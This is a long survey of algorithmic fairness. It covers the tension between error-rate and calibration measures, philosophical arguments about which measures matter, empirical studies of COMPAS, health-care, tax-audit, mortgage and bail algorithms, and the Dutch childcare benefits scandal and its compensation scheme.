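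The sum has two weaknesses as a guide to action. First, unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other, so a small total can hide two large problems. Second, accuracy here means matching the recorded label, which may differ from what people did. In the earlier example, if investigators caught twice the share of cheats in one group as in the other, a model that predicts their records more accurately has a smaller budget but is no fairer to the people it describes.

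The conflict is also less severe if the measures only have to be close rather than equal. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) calculated which combinations of error rates are possible when designers tolerate small differences, then searched for suitable models on five real datasets. They found many that kept false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of flags close together despite moderate differences in base rates. For example, the identity allows a system to keep every gap within three percentage points when base rates are 20 and 25 percent: it could catch 60 and 58 percent of true cases, with 30 and 27 percent of its flags wrong and false positive rates of 6.4 and 7.2 percent.

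Larger differences in base rates are harder to offset with small tolerances. With base rates of 20 and 40 percent, even if the second group is allowed to score five points lower on each of the other two measures, its false positive rate is still 12.2 percent, almost six points higher than the first group's. Tolerances also need to be chosen carefully when rates are low. Bell and colleagues suggest that a difference of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use, but if the false positive rates are 6 and 11 percent, innocent people in one group face nearly double the risk of being wrongly classified.

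Exact equality is also possible on a smaller set of measures. According to *On Fairness and Calibration*, a calibrated score can have one error rate, such as the false negative rate, that is equal across groups, but no method of achieving this does better than randomising a share of an existing model's predictions. Equalising the rate therefore means discarding information about some people.

### Which measures matter morally

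If a system must fail some measure, it matters whether failing that measure wrongs anyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a system can fail most of them without wronging anyone. In his example, a system predicts whose coin will land heads. Every coin has its true chance of heads printed on it, and the system predicts heads whenever that chance is above one half. In one room, half the people hold coins with a 90 percent chance and half hold coins with a 10 percent chance. In another room, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. About half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. Yet among people who get tails, the system wrongly predicted heads for 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. Of its heads predictions, 10 percent are wrong in the first room and 40 percent in the second. The system therefore fails both equal error rates and predictive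 parity, although it is calibrated. It used the best information that exists, and it is hard to see what anyone in the second room could complain about. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* names Hedden and Robert Long among the theorists who deny that unequal false positive rates amount to unfairness.

*People Are Not Coins*, a reply to Hedden summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that these measures are not necessary for fairness in every system. It denies that his argument covers most automated decision systems in use today, and holds that the measures may be necessary for some of them. One good reason to resist the comparison with coins is that a coin's chance of heads is fixed and printed on it, whereas a lender estimates a borrower's chance of repaying from data that someone chose to collect. If predictions are worse for one group because nobody paid for better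 data about it, its members have a complaint, and unequal error rates are one way to discover it. Hedden's example shows that unequal rates do not prove unfairness, but they are still useful as a warning.

Calibration survives the coin example, but it also has critics. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not treat a lack of calibration as unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Calibration by sex and by age also does not guarantee calibration for combinations of the two. Suppose there are equal numbers of older women, younger women, older men and younger men, and everyone receives a score of 25 percent. If the outcome occurs for 40 percent of older women and younger men but only 10 percent of younger women and older men, the score is right for each sex and each age group but wrong for all four combinations.

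Deborah Hellman's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two complaints that a wrongly flagged person might make. The first is comparative, that the system makes this mistake more often with people like her. The second is that nobody should face an investigation on such weak evidence, however the system treats others. Some scholars would not call the second a complaint about fairness. Measures that compare groups can address only the first. A system whose flags are wrong 75 percent of the time in every group passes the comparison, but the second complaint still applies.

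Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, proposes to settle the conflict between fairness measures by assigning them to separate questions. He holds that a procedure is fair to the individuals it assesses when its predictions are equally reliable across groups, and that unequal error rates bear instead on whether benefits and burdens are justly distributed. He worries that if all the measures count equally, developers will go "fairness shopping" and report whichever suits them.

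Hinsch's main argument is that officials should assess the risk of error using what they know. The false positive rate is the share of innocent people who are flagged, but an official who already knew who was innocent would not need a prediction. Once the system has flagged someone, the official should use all the available evidence, including the flag. The relevant risk of error is then the false discovery rate, the share of flagged people who are innocent. In Hinsch's example, an airline passenger knows that he is not carrying a bomb, so from his own point of view his risk of a wrongful search is the false positive rate. Security staff cannot rely on that knowledge, and Hinsch denies that they must always act as if they could.

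That is right about the officer at the gate but less convincing about the agency that chose the screening system. The agency can estimate how often a rule will stop innocent people without knowing who is innocent, and it can compare rules on that basis before adopting one. Hinsch also describes equal reliability as an equal risk of misclassification. In the table above, flags are equally reliable, but the system wrongly flags 5.1 percent of the first group and 10.3 percent of the second. The risk is equal only among people it has already flagged. The coin example is also a problem for his view, because its predictions are not equally reliable in the two rooms, yet nobody has done anything unfair.

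Hinsch accepts that unequal burdens matter, but he also asks that the burden on each person be proportionate and that the overall distribution be just. A poor credit score, for example, can hurt someone on a low income far more than a well-paid professional. He leaves it to a fair political process to set the acceptable limit. He rejects fairness to groups because, he argues, a group cannot be treated unfairly if none of its members is.

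Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, propose a more useful role for group measures. On their account, evaluators first decide how benefits and harms should ideally be distributed among individuals. Since no real system achieves this ideal, they then check whether departures from it fall more heavily on some groups. Equality is not always the right ideal. If ten people each need five units of food to survive and there are only forty units, equal shares of four would kill everyone, while unequal shares could save eight. A group measure therefore cannot show that a system is just, but it can show which groups are most affected when the system falls short of its goal, provided that someone has defined that goal.

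### Like cases and unjust backgrounds

Hinsch's division depends on being able to tell whether a procedure treats people equally without asking how they came to be in their positions. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, deny that this is possible. They start from the old principle that a fair procedure treats like cases alike, and apply it to a mortgage lender with an accurate model. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district that lenders once refused to serve, with underfunded schools and a polluting road nearby. A fourth applicant has had no comparable disadvantage. The model treats all four alike because their credit risks are equal.

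Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that these are not like cases, because injustice helps to explain the risk of the first three. Injustice is a confounder, a common cause of both the inputs (such as a postcode) and the outcome (default). The model can remain accurate for as long as the injustice lasts. They conclude that procedural justice requires designers to include information about the effects of structural injustice, and users to think about the system's outputs, gather more evidence when unsure, and delay judgement if necessary.

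The argument identifies something that equal scores conceal, but it does not settle what the lender should do. If the single mother really is likely to default, a loan could leave her worse off, as Liu and colleagues showed with their model. The lender might give her longer to repay, or a public body might guarantee the loan. Hinsch could support either measure as distributive justice. The practical disagreement is about who has the duty to act. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach place that duty partly on whoever runs the procedure, whereas Hinsch can find no fault with the procedure and leave the remaining problem to politics.

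*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) looks at the evidence instead of the applicants. It compares two systems that direct police patrols. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city and, when someone reports a violent crime, searches nearby footage for suspects. Both send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, and both expose more innocent people there to stops and searches. Yet many people find the forecast less fair.

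Existing theories have difficulty explaining why the forecast and the camera seem different. They would still seem different if one raised the forecast's threshold until its false positive rates matched the camera's. Race influences the output of both systems, since segregation and disinvestment helped to concentrate crime in these areas. Hellman's objection to compounding injustice, meaning decisions that add a new harm to an old wrong, also applies to both. The fact that one system predicts while the other observes does not explain the difference alone, because few people object when police expect pickpockets at a busy station.

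Loi and colleagues propose testing evidence by asking whether it would still be informative in a similar world without the relevant injustice. Footage of a crime passes this test. Past crime locations would mostly lose their predictive value, they argue, because crime would be spread more evenly without segregation and exclusion. A forecast based on stations or nightlife districts passes, since crime would gather there even in a just society. Evidence that fails the test calls for more caution when it leads to punishment; the paper treats supportive uses, such as improving the physical surroundings, separately. The claim is limited to fairness, and cameras may be worse for privacy.

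The test gives a clear answer in the cases that inspired it. It is harder to apply where nobody knows what a just society would look like, and people will disagree about how much crime would still cluster in one. It also overlooks some injustice that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want to capture, because it examines the link between evidence and outcome but not why some people have more of the evidence against them. A low income would probably help to predict missed payments in a just society too, so income passes the test. But injustice may be why a particular applicant has a low income, or why so many members of her group do.

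### Green's escape from the impossibility

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between measures looks so severe because researchers examine one decision in isolation, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. Its limits are clearest when predictions are perfect. Suppose a court could predict without error who would reoffend. Its predictions would satisfy calibration and equal error rates at once. But if poverty and segregation had raised one group's rate of reoffending, the court would still jail a larger share of that group while satisfying both measures.

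His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, has three steps. Reformers first ask whether the gap between groups reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If neither is true, the ordinary measures are appropriate. Otherwise, the second step is to look for reforms both before and after the decision. The third is to ask whether an algorithm would help, which it may not.

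For people awaiting trial, the reforms before the decision include better access to education, welfare and housing, which can reduce crime and so narrow the gap in risk. The reforms after it weaken the link between high risk and punishment. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies without seeing reoffending rise. Others offer high-risk defendants support. Software can find people who need such help or automatically clear old criminal records.

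Whether this escapes the theorem depends on the reform. Narrowing the gap in risk changes p, the base rate, in the identity. Equal base rates would remove the conflict, but they are already one of the theorem's exceptions. Equalizing them may also take decades, and until then a court or welfare office that uses predictions still has to decide which inequality to accept.

The identity still holds when the consequences of a decision are softened. In the example above, the false positive rates would still be 6.4 and 17.1 percent, but the 180 people wrongly flagged in the second group might receive a letter offering help with a form instead of losing their benefits. That would be a large improvement that none of the measures would reflect. If the help is scarce, errors matter again, because people the system misses go without it. Green partly concedes the point, writing that without these harms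 the impossibility would not arise "or, at least, would not be so concerning", and he accepts that his approach does not end all conflict between values. He asks whether the decision should carry such consequences instead of how to divide the errors, and for many public systems that is the better question to ask first.

Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, show mathematically one way around the impossibility theorems. In their model, people decide whether to comply with a rule based on how they expect the system to classify them and the consequences. The designer first equalises the groups' error rates by adding randomness to the decisions, then adjusts the rewards or penalties until both groups comply equally often. This makes the base rates equal, which satisfies predictive parity as well. However, the same decision may then carry a larger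 fine or benefit for one group than for another. Societies already accept something similar when they scale fines to income, but a fine that varied by race would be much harder to defend. Penn and Patty also identify conditions under which equal consequences are compatible with the other criteria, and they state that their results do not contradict the theorems.

Their result does not show that Green's reforms require unequal penalties. It applies when each group's circumstances are fixed and only the incentives change, whereas Green wants to change the circumstances. Better schools and housing could bring the groups' base rates closer together while every defendant faced the same rules.

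## Statistical studies of systems in use

To find out whether a mechanism operates in practice, researchers need a system's scores, the characteristics of the people it scored, and a record of what happened to them afterwards. A few American courts, hospitals and agencies have supplied all three, some unwillingly. Most of the studies describe systems between about 2008 and 2018, and several of those systems or the laws around them have since changed.

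### COMPAS and its critics

In 2016 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, published an analysis of COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe (now called Equivant), derived the score from 137 questions that defendants answered or that staff filled in from criminal records. None of the questions was about race. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) describe how they obtained the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who was arrested again within two years. The table gives their counts for the Black and white defendants in the two-year data, with a medium or high score treated as a prediction of reoffending.

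| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Medium or high score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |

Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. White defendants who were arrested again were more likely than their Black counterparts to have received a low score.

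Northpointe rejected these conclusions in a technical reply later that year, arguing that ProPublica had compared the wrong errors. It said a judge sees the score but not the future, and so needs to know how often a high score is right. On that measure the groups were similar, at 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants. Both sides' calculations were correct. The recorded base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and Chouldechova's theorem shows that the two measures conflict when base rates differ.

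Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica applied its two-year limit. Among people with less than two years of follow-up, ProPublica rightly dropped those without a new arrest but kept those with one. This left too many reoffenders in the data and raised the overall rate of new arrests from about 36 to about 45 percent. Correcting the mistake does not change the false positive rate, because that rate is calculated only among people with no new arrest, but the false discovery rates in the table are too low for both groups.

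ProPublica also argued that Black defendants received higher COMPAS scores than white defendants of similar age and criminal record. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, which reconstructed part of the secret COMPAS formula from public data, disputes this. The score falls with age along a curve, and if an analysis assumes a straight line, the leftover effect of age can look like an effect of race. The paper also suggests that COMPAS scores may often be miscomputed, which could add years to somebody's time in prison. A defendant who cannot see the calculation has little chance of finding such a mistake.

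None of these corrections deals with the label, which recorded arrests rather than crimes. The county's files contain no independent record of who committed crimes, so nobody could use them to measure how much of the difference in base rates came from policing.

### Spending as a measure of illness

Researchers studying an American health programme had a second record to compare with the label. Many health systems offer patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a team of nurses to coordinate their care. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to pick candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The researchers had the scores, the insurance claims used to calculate them, and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and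 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3 percent and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The bias in the algorithm, which did not use race, came from the label it was trained to predict. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but need is hard to measure, while insurers record all spending. The developer therefore trained the model to predict each patient's total cost in the following year. In this hospital, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than white patients with the same specific illnesses. All of these patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other likely causes, including difficulty with transport, jobs and child care that leave no time for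 appointments, distrust of medicine, and doctors' treatment of Black patients.

A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. When the hospital applies the same cut-off to everyone, Black patients have to be sicker than white patients to be selected. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

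A routine fairness check could have missed this. In the top 5 percent of scores, later care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the score was close to calibrated for cost, the outcome the developer had chosen. The gap appeared only when the researchers compared scores with illness. A count of diagnoses is itself an imperfect measure of illness, since people who see doctors less often may have undiagnosed conditions. But laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

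To estimate how many places were affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This is the study's best-known figure, but the simulation relied on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no one can know in advance. In a more practical test, the researchers trained three new models on the same inputs, changing only the label.

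| Label | Black patients in the top 3 percent | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost almost doubled the Black share of the group. The group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, but the lower share of spending is a drawback only if the programme's purpose is to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues consider cost a reasonable choice for a developer, and the rest of the industry also used it.

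Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined, 19.2 percent were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have made that share 18.3 percent, and choosing those predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When the researchers and the company replaced the cost label with an index combining cost and health, the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They planned to build the change into a later version of the product. The study remains the clearest demonstration that a better label can remove most of a disparity without a special fairness technique. This was possible because everyone agreed on what the programme was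 for, and cost was a poor measure of it.

### What the tax authority chose to predict

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, had a harder choice of label, because both options measured real violations of tax law. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analysed about 148 million returns for the 2014 tax year and the 780,000 audits that followed. The study, published in The Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2025, is among the strongest recent studies of a public system.

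The IRS does not record race. The researchers therefore estimated the probability b that each filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and neighbourhood, and calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. One method counts each return partly as Black and partly as non-Black, in proportion to b. The other fits a straight line to audits as b rises and takes the slope. Let D be the true gap, Y whether the IRS audited a return, and B whether the filer was in fact Black. In large samples the two results are

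weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

slope estimate = D + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

If both covariances are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The covariance in the first line is positive if Black filers face more audits than other filers with the same estimated probability of being Black. The one in the second line is positive if, among people of the same race, those with names and addresses more typical of Black Americans face more audits. Both conditions held in about 2.5 million North Carolina tax records that the researchers had matched to voter files stating people's race.

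The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The two estimates of the gap were 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. At the time, the IRS audited only about half a percent of all returns. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that is worth more to those with children. The IRS audits these claimants unusually often, a practice that goes back to a 1997 deal in which House Republicans and the Clinton administration kept the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. The high audit rate for claimants does not fully explain the gap, because the IRS also audited Black claimants far more often than other claimants. The difference was greatest for unmarried men with dependants, at over four percentage points.

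Software selected most of these claimants for audit without using race. Black claimants had a higher audit rate at every level of underreported tax, so differences in underreporting did not explain the gap either. To look for the cause, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of taxpayers whom the IRS had picked at random. Random audits avoid the problem of selective labels because they also reveal the errors of people whom the software would not have selected. The researchers then simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, keeping the total number of audits of credit claimants the same.

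| Rule for choosing credit claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

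The gap reverses when the goal changes from finding wrongly claimed credits to finding all unpaid tax. People who overclaim credits have usually claimed a child they were not entitled to claim. Black claimants made this error more often, probably in part because fewer of them were married and the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child, even one they help to support. The largest sums of unpaid tax come from business owners, disproportionately not Black, who hide so much income that they appear poor enough for the earned income credit. These sums can be larger because there is no limit on how much income a person can hide, while the credit was capped at $6,143 in 2014.

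Prediction errors widened the gap further. It would have been about 1.1 percentage points with perfect knowledge of overclaims, but it was 1.75 under the simulated prediction model and almost 2 under the IRS's own selection. One possible reason is that the birth certificates of children claimed by Black taxpayers more often lack the father's name, which gives the IRS less to check a claim against. The IRS also conducts many of the audits by post and freezes the refund until they end. If the taxpayer does not reply, it generally refuses the credit. Black taxpayers fail to reply more often, and a missing reply does not prove that the claim was wrong, so the results of ordinary audits are doubtful labels for training the next model.

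Switching to the broader goal would raise the total cost of audits almost tenfold. Auditing a credit claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, compared with about $23 for any other claimant, and the share of audited returns with such income would rise from 3 percent to 93 percent. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the additional unpaid tax found would be worth much more than the added cost, but with a fixed staff the IRS would have to do fewer audits. The new rule would also leave a racial gap in the opposite direction, somewhat larger than actual underreporting would produce. An agency that wanted equal audit rates would need to mix the two goals.

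Congress does not require the IRS to prioritize overclaimed credits, so the agency decides whether to do so. In September 2023, the IRS commissioner told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee that the agency would substantially reduce the number of audits by mail that focus on these credits. The 2014 figures therefore reflect a policy the IRS has since said it would change.

### More accurate predictions of mortgage default

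The health and tax studies both found a better target for prediction. In lending, the target is less controversial because banks have an obvious interest in knowing who will default. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared traditional statistical models with machine learning for predicting default on American mortgages. Machine learning predicted better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit. When the researchers put the predictions into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, differences in interest rates grew both between groups and within them, though the gap in who could get a loan narrowed slightly.

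A small example shows how greater accuracy can have this effect. Suppose an old model cannot distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk borrowers among 80 white and 20 Black applicants. It gives them all a 6 percent risk of default, so the lender charges them the same rate. A better model assigns a 4 percent risk to 75 of them and a 12 percent risk to the other 25. The average is still 6 percent. But if the riskier set includes 10 of the 20 Black borrowers and only 15 of the 80 white borrowers, the average predicted risk becomes 8 percent for Black borrowers and 5.5 percent for white borrowers.

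Machine learning may widen the gap in this way by detecting more complicated relationships between default and legitimate facts, such as income and loan size, or by reconstructing a borrower's race from those facts. Fuster and colleagues attribute most of the change to the first. If they are right, removing proxies for race from the data would do little to close the gap, and a lender that wanted to close it would have to accept less accurate prices or change something else about the loan. Their study simulated prices and did not observe what a lender using the new model charged. It also relied on loans that banks had granted, so it could not show how rejected applicants would have repaid.

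### Bail decisions in New York and Kentucky

These comparisons are between versions of the same system, but the usual alternative to software is a person. The strongest evidence in favour of software comes from bail decisions. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017, final version 2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. It mainly predicted whether a defendant would fail to return to court, the risk that New York law required judges to consider.

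Court records also have the problem of selective labels, so the researchers compared strict and lenient judges, whose cases were similar because the courts assigned them roughly at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The algorithm starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose behaviour is on record, and picks the 10 it rates riskiest to jail. That leaves 80 people released, the same number as under the strict judge, and the researchers can compare how many in each group failed to return to court. The method never requires a guess about defendants whom every judge would have jailed.

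The algorithm did much better than the judges. It could have reduced failures to return by about a quarter while jailing as many people as they did, or jailed about 42 percent fewer people with no increase in failures. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and more than half of those released did not come back. Cases from a national dataset gave similar results. The researchers also trained a model to predict judges' decisions, and concluded that judges tend to react to irrelevant details as if they were informative. Mullainathan, who worked on both this study and the health programme study, has since written that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that one judge's decisions vary from day to day.

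The designers could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail while losing only a little of the improvement. To do this, they had to limit the racial composition of the group that the algorithm could jail. This was possible because the judges' mistakes were so large.

That is a serious objection to replacing biased software with unaided human judgement. But the result comes from a simulation in which the algorithm made every decision. Judges may also have had good reasons for some choices that look like errors, such as the effect of jail on a defendant's children, and the algorithm did not account for them. The decision has also changed since then, because New York stopped judges from setting cash bail for most misdemeanours and non-violent felonies from January 2020.

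Legislators give judges a risk score and leave the decision to them. Kentucky did so in 2011, with a law that required judges to consider the score and made release without a money payment the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the default if they gave a reason. The economist Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that the gap between white and Black defendants' rates of release without payment grew after the law took effect.

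Albright traced this to how judges used the score. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the new default more often than judges in counties with more Black residents, so white defendants gained more across the state as a whole. Among moderate-risk defendants, the same judge was also more likely to override the default for a Black defendant than for a similar white defendant. Examining the score alone would have revealed neither pattern. The New York results concern what would happen if everyone followed the predictions, so these findings do not contradict them. They do mean that a prediction of what an algorithm could achieve is a poor guide to what happens when officials can follow it for some people and ignore it for others.

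### Better outcomes and rarer access

How well these studies could explain the disparities they found depended mainly on the quality of their outcome data. Random tax audits provide about the best such data, because examiners check nearly every line of a return whether or not it looked suspicious. The health researchers could similarly check the label against laboratory results. Courts have no comparable data, so a study of a risk score can measure unequal errors precisely without establishing their cause.

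The other requirement is access, which depends largely on the system's owner. Obermeyer and colleagues had a model's inputs, predictions and stated objective, which outside researchers seldom get for a commercial product. ProPublica got scores but not the calculations behind them, which Northpointe called proprietary. Researchers had long suspected that tax audits fell unevenly by race, but tax returns are private and the IRS keeps its selection methods secret. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* recounts that the study became possible after President Biden signed an order on his first day in office in 2021 telling federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team on anonymised returns. The IRS still let the researchers publish only limited details of how it chose people to audit. President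 Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

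## Investigations and inquiries into welfare systems

Parliamentary committees, regulators and journalists can get evidence that statisticians rarely see, such as internal memos, sworn testimony and letters sent to families. This evidence lets them trace how a software system's decision affected a particular household. Because they usually investigate systems that have already gone wrong, their findings don't show how common the harm is. The best-documented case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud.

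### How the Dutch risk model used nationality

The Dutch state pays part of parents' registered childcare costs in advance and later works out what each family was entitled to, so a family can end up owing money. From 2011 the tax authority's benefits office focused increasingly on fraud, partly because of pressure from politicians. That pressure grew after a criminal gang brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names.

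In 2013 the office introduced what it called a risk classification model. The fullest account of it is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. Each month the model scored every application from 0 to 1, and staff checked the 100 highest-scoring applications by hand. They could not see which indicators had produced a score.

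One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. On the scorecard for May 2018, the two possible answers were nine points apart. The office's director told the regulator that being non-Dutch raised the estimated risk but could not produce a high score by itself. The office had a reason to know people's nationality, since foreigners qualify for the benefit only if they live in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence and treated all non-Dutch applicants as a greater risk.

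The regulator found the use of nationality as an indicator unlawful, because the office could have used less intrusive data, and discriminatory, because nothing justified the difference in treatment. The office had already dropped the indicator in October 2018, after retraining showed that it no longer helped to predict errors. The designers had entered nationality directly, so no proxy was involved.

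The model counted Dutch citizens with a second passport as Dutch, but accounts of the scandal often get this wrong. *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026), for example, says that the system's design penalised dual nationality. Officials investigating suspected organised fraud were the ones who looked up second nationalities, and in two investigations they requested details of every applicant of a particular nationality. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it held no data on dual nationality and did not select people by nationality. The director of the benefits office conceded in April 2019 that this was incorrect.

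The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all the applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely as parents of Dutch descent to face checks, as NL Times reported in *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). The nationality indicator cannot explain all of this disparity, because many people of foreign descent are Dutch citizens, and the indicator could not have raised their scores.

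### What happened to a flagged family

After a high score, the office could hold back a payment and ask for documents. Under the repayment rules described in Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parents' share of the cost was enough for the office to reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future payments.

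This rule was hardest on poor families. Suppose a low-income family and a high-income family each spent €12,000 a year on childcare. The state reimbursed up to 96 percent of the cost for families on low incomes and 33.3 percent for those on high incomes, so the poorer family could receive €11,520 and the richer one about €4,000. If both forgot the same signature and had to repay the full amount, the poorer family would owe nearly three times as much.

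Staff could label a parent a fraudster over any error, however small. If that parent also owed more than €3,000, or had received more than €10,000 in a year, the office assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. Such parents lost the right to repay in instalments. The office used the €3,000 limit only to process thousands of requests for instalment plans faster. It also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim money whether or not an accusation was true.

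A mother named Gerda told Dutch News that the tax office had decided she had committed fraud, stopped all her benefits and ordered her and her husband to repay their childcare costs at €1,500 a month, more than she earned (*Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress*, 2024). As they fell behind, the penalties rose from €30,000 to €170,000, and their two young daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the childcare benefits scandal, but that total does not show how many they would have removed anyway. According to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026), both of Gerda's daughters were living at home again by September 2026, but the government had put on hold its promise to re-examine the files of all the children taken into care.

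### Why appeals failed

Parents needed to know the reason for a decision to contest it, but the office consistently refused to explain its decisions. It often did not answer when parents asked which document was missing or which figure was wrong. It also kept the workings of the model from journalists, members of parliament and oversight bodies.

The courts offered parents little protection. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted that a parent who had failed to pay part of the required contribution could lose the whole benefit. The chairman of the data protection authority later told a parliamentary inquiry that the government had violated people's right to defend themselves properly before a judge, as NL Times reported in *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023). Four government advisory bodies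 also warned in 2016 and 2017 that the design of the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, but their warnings did not help.

A first Dutch parliamentary committee reported in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all contributed to the wrong done to parents accused of childcare fraud, according to Dutch News' *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020). The cabinet resigned the following month. In November 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021).

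A second committee could question witnesses under oath and held 40 hearings. Its findings, summarised in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), mostly concerned law and money rather than software. The committee found that Parliament had passed laws that blurred the difference between fraud and mistakes, and had made claimants responsible for the accuracy of complicated forms. Budget cuts had encouraged agencies to look for fraud that did not exist. The administrative courts had known how devastating the policy was but ignored the harm. The committee also blamed members of parliament and journalists for demanding tougher action. It warned that the same thing could happen again, and recommended abolishing the benefits system and giving people a right to personal contact with officials.

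### Compensation in 2026

By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. The government told the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2026), that about 60 percent got the minimum, and it has budgeted €11.3 billion for the whole operation. The compensation process has also involved classification errors. About 14,740 parents, a third of those recognised, had failed a quick first test, and officials recognised them only after a full assessment that included the parent's own account.

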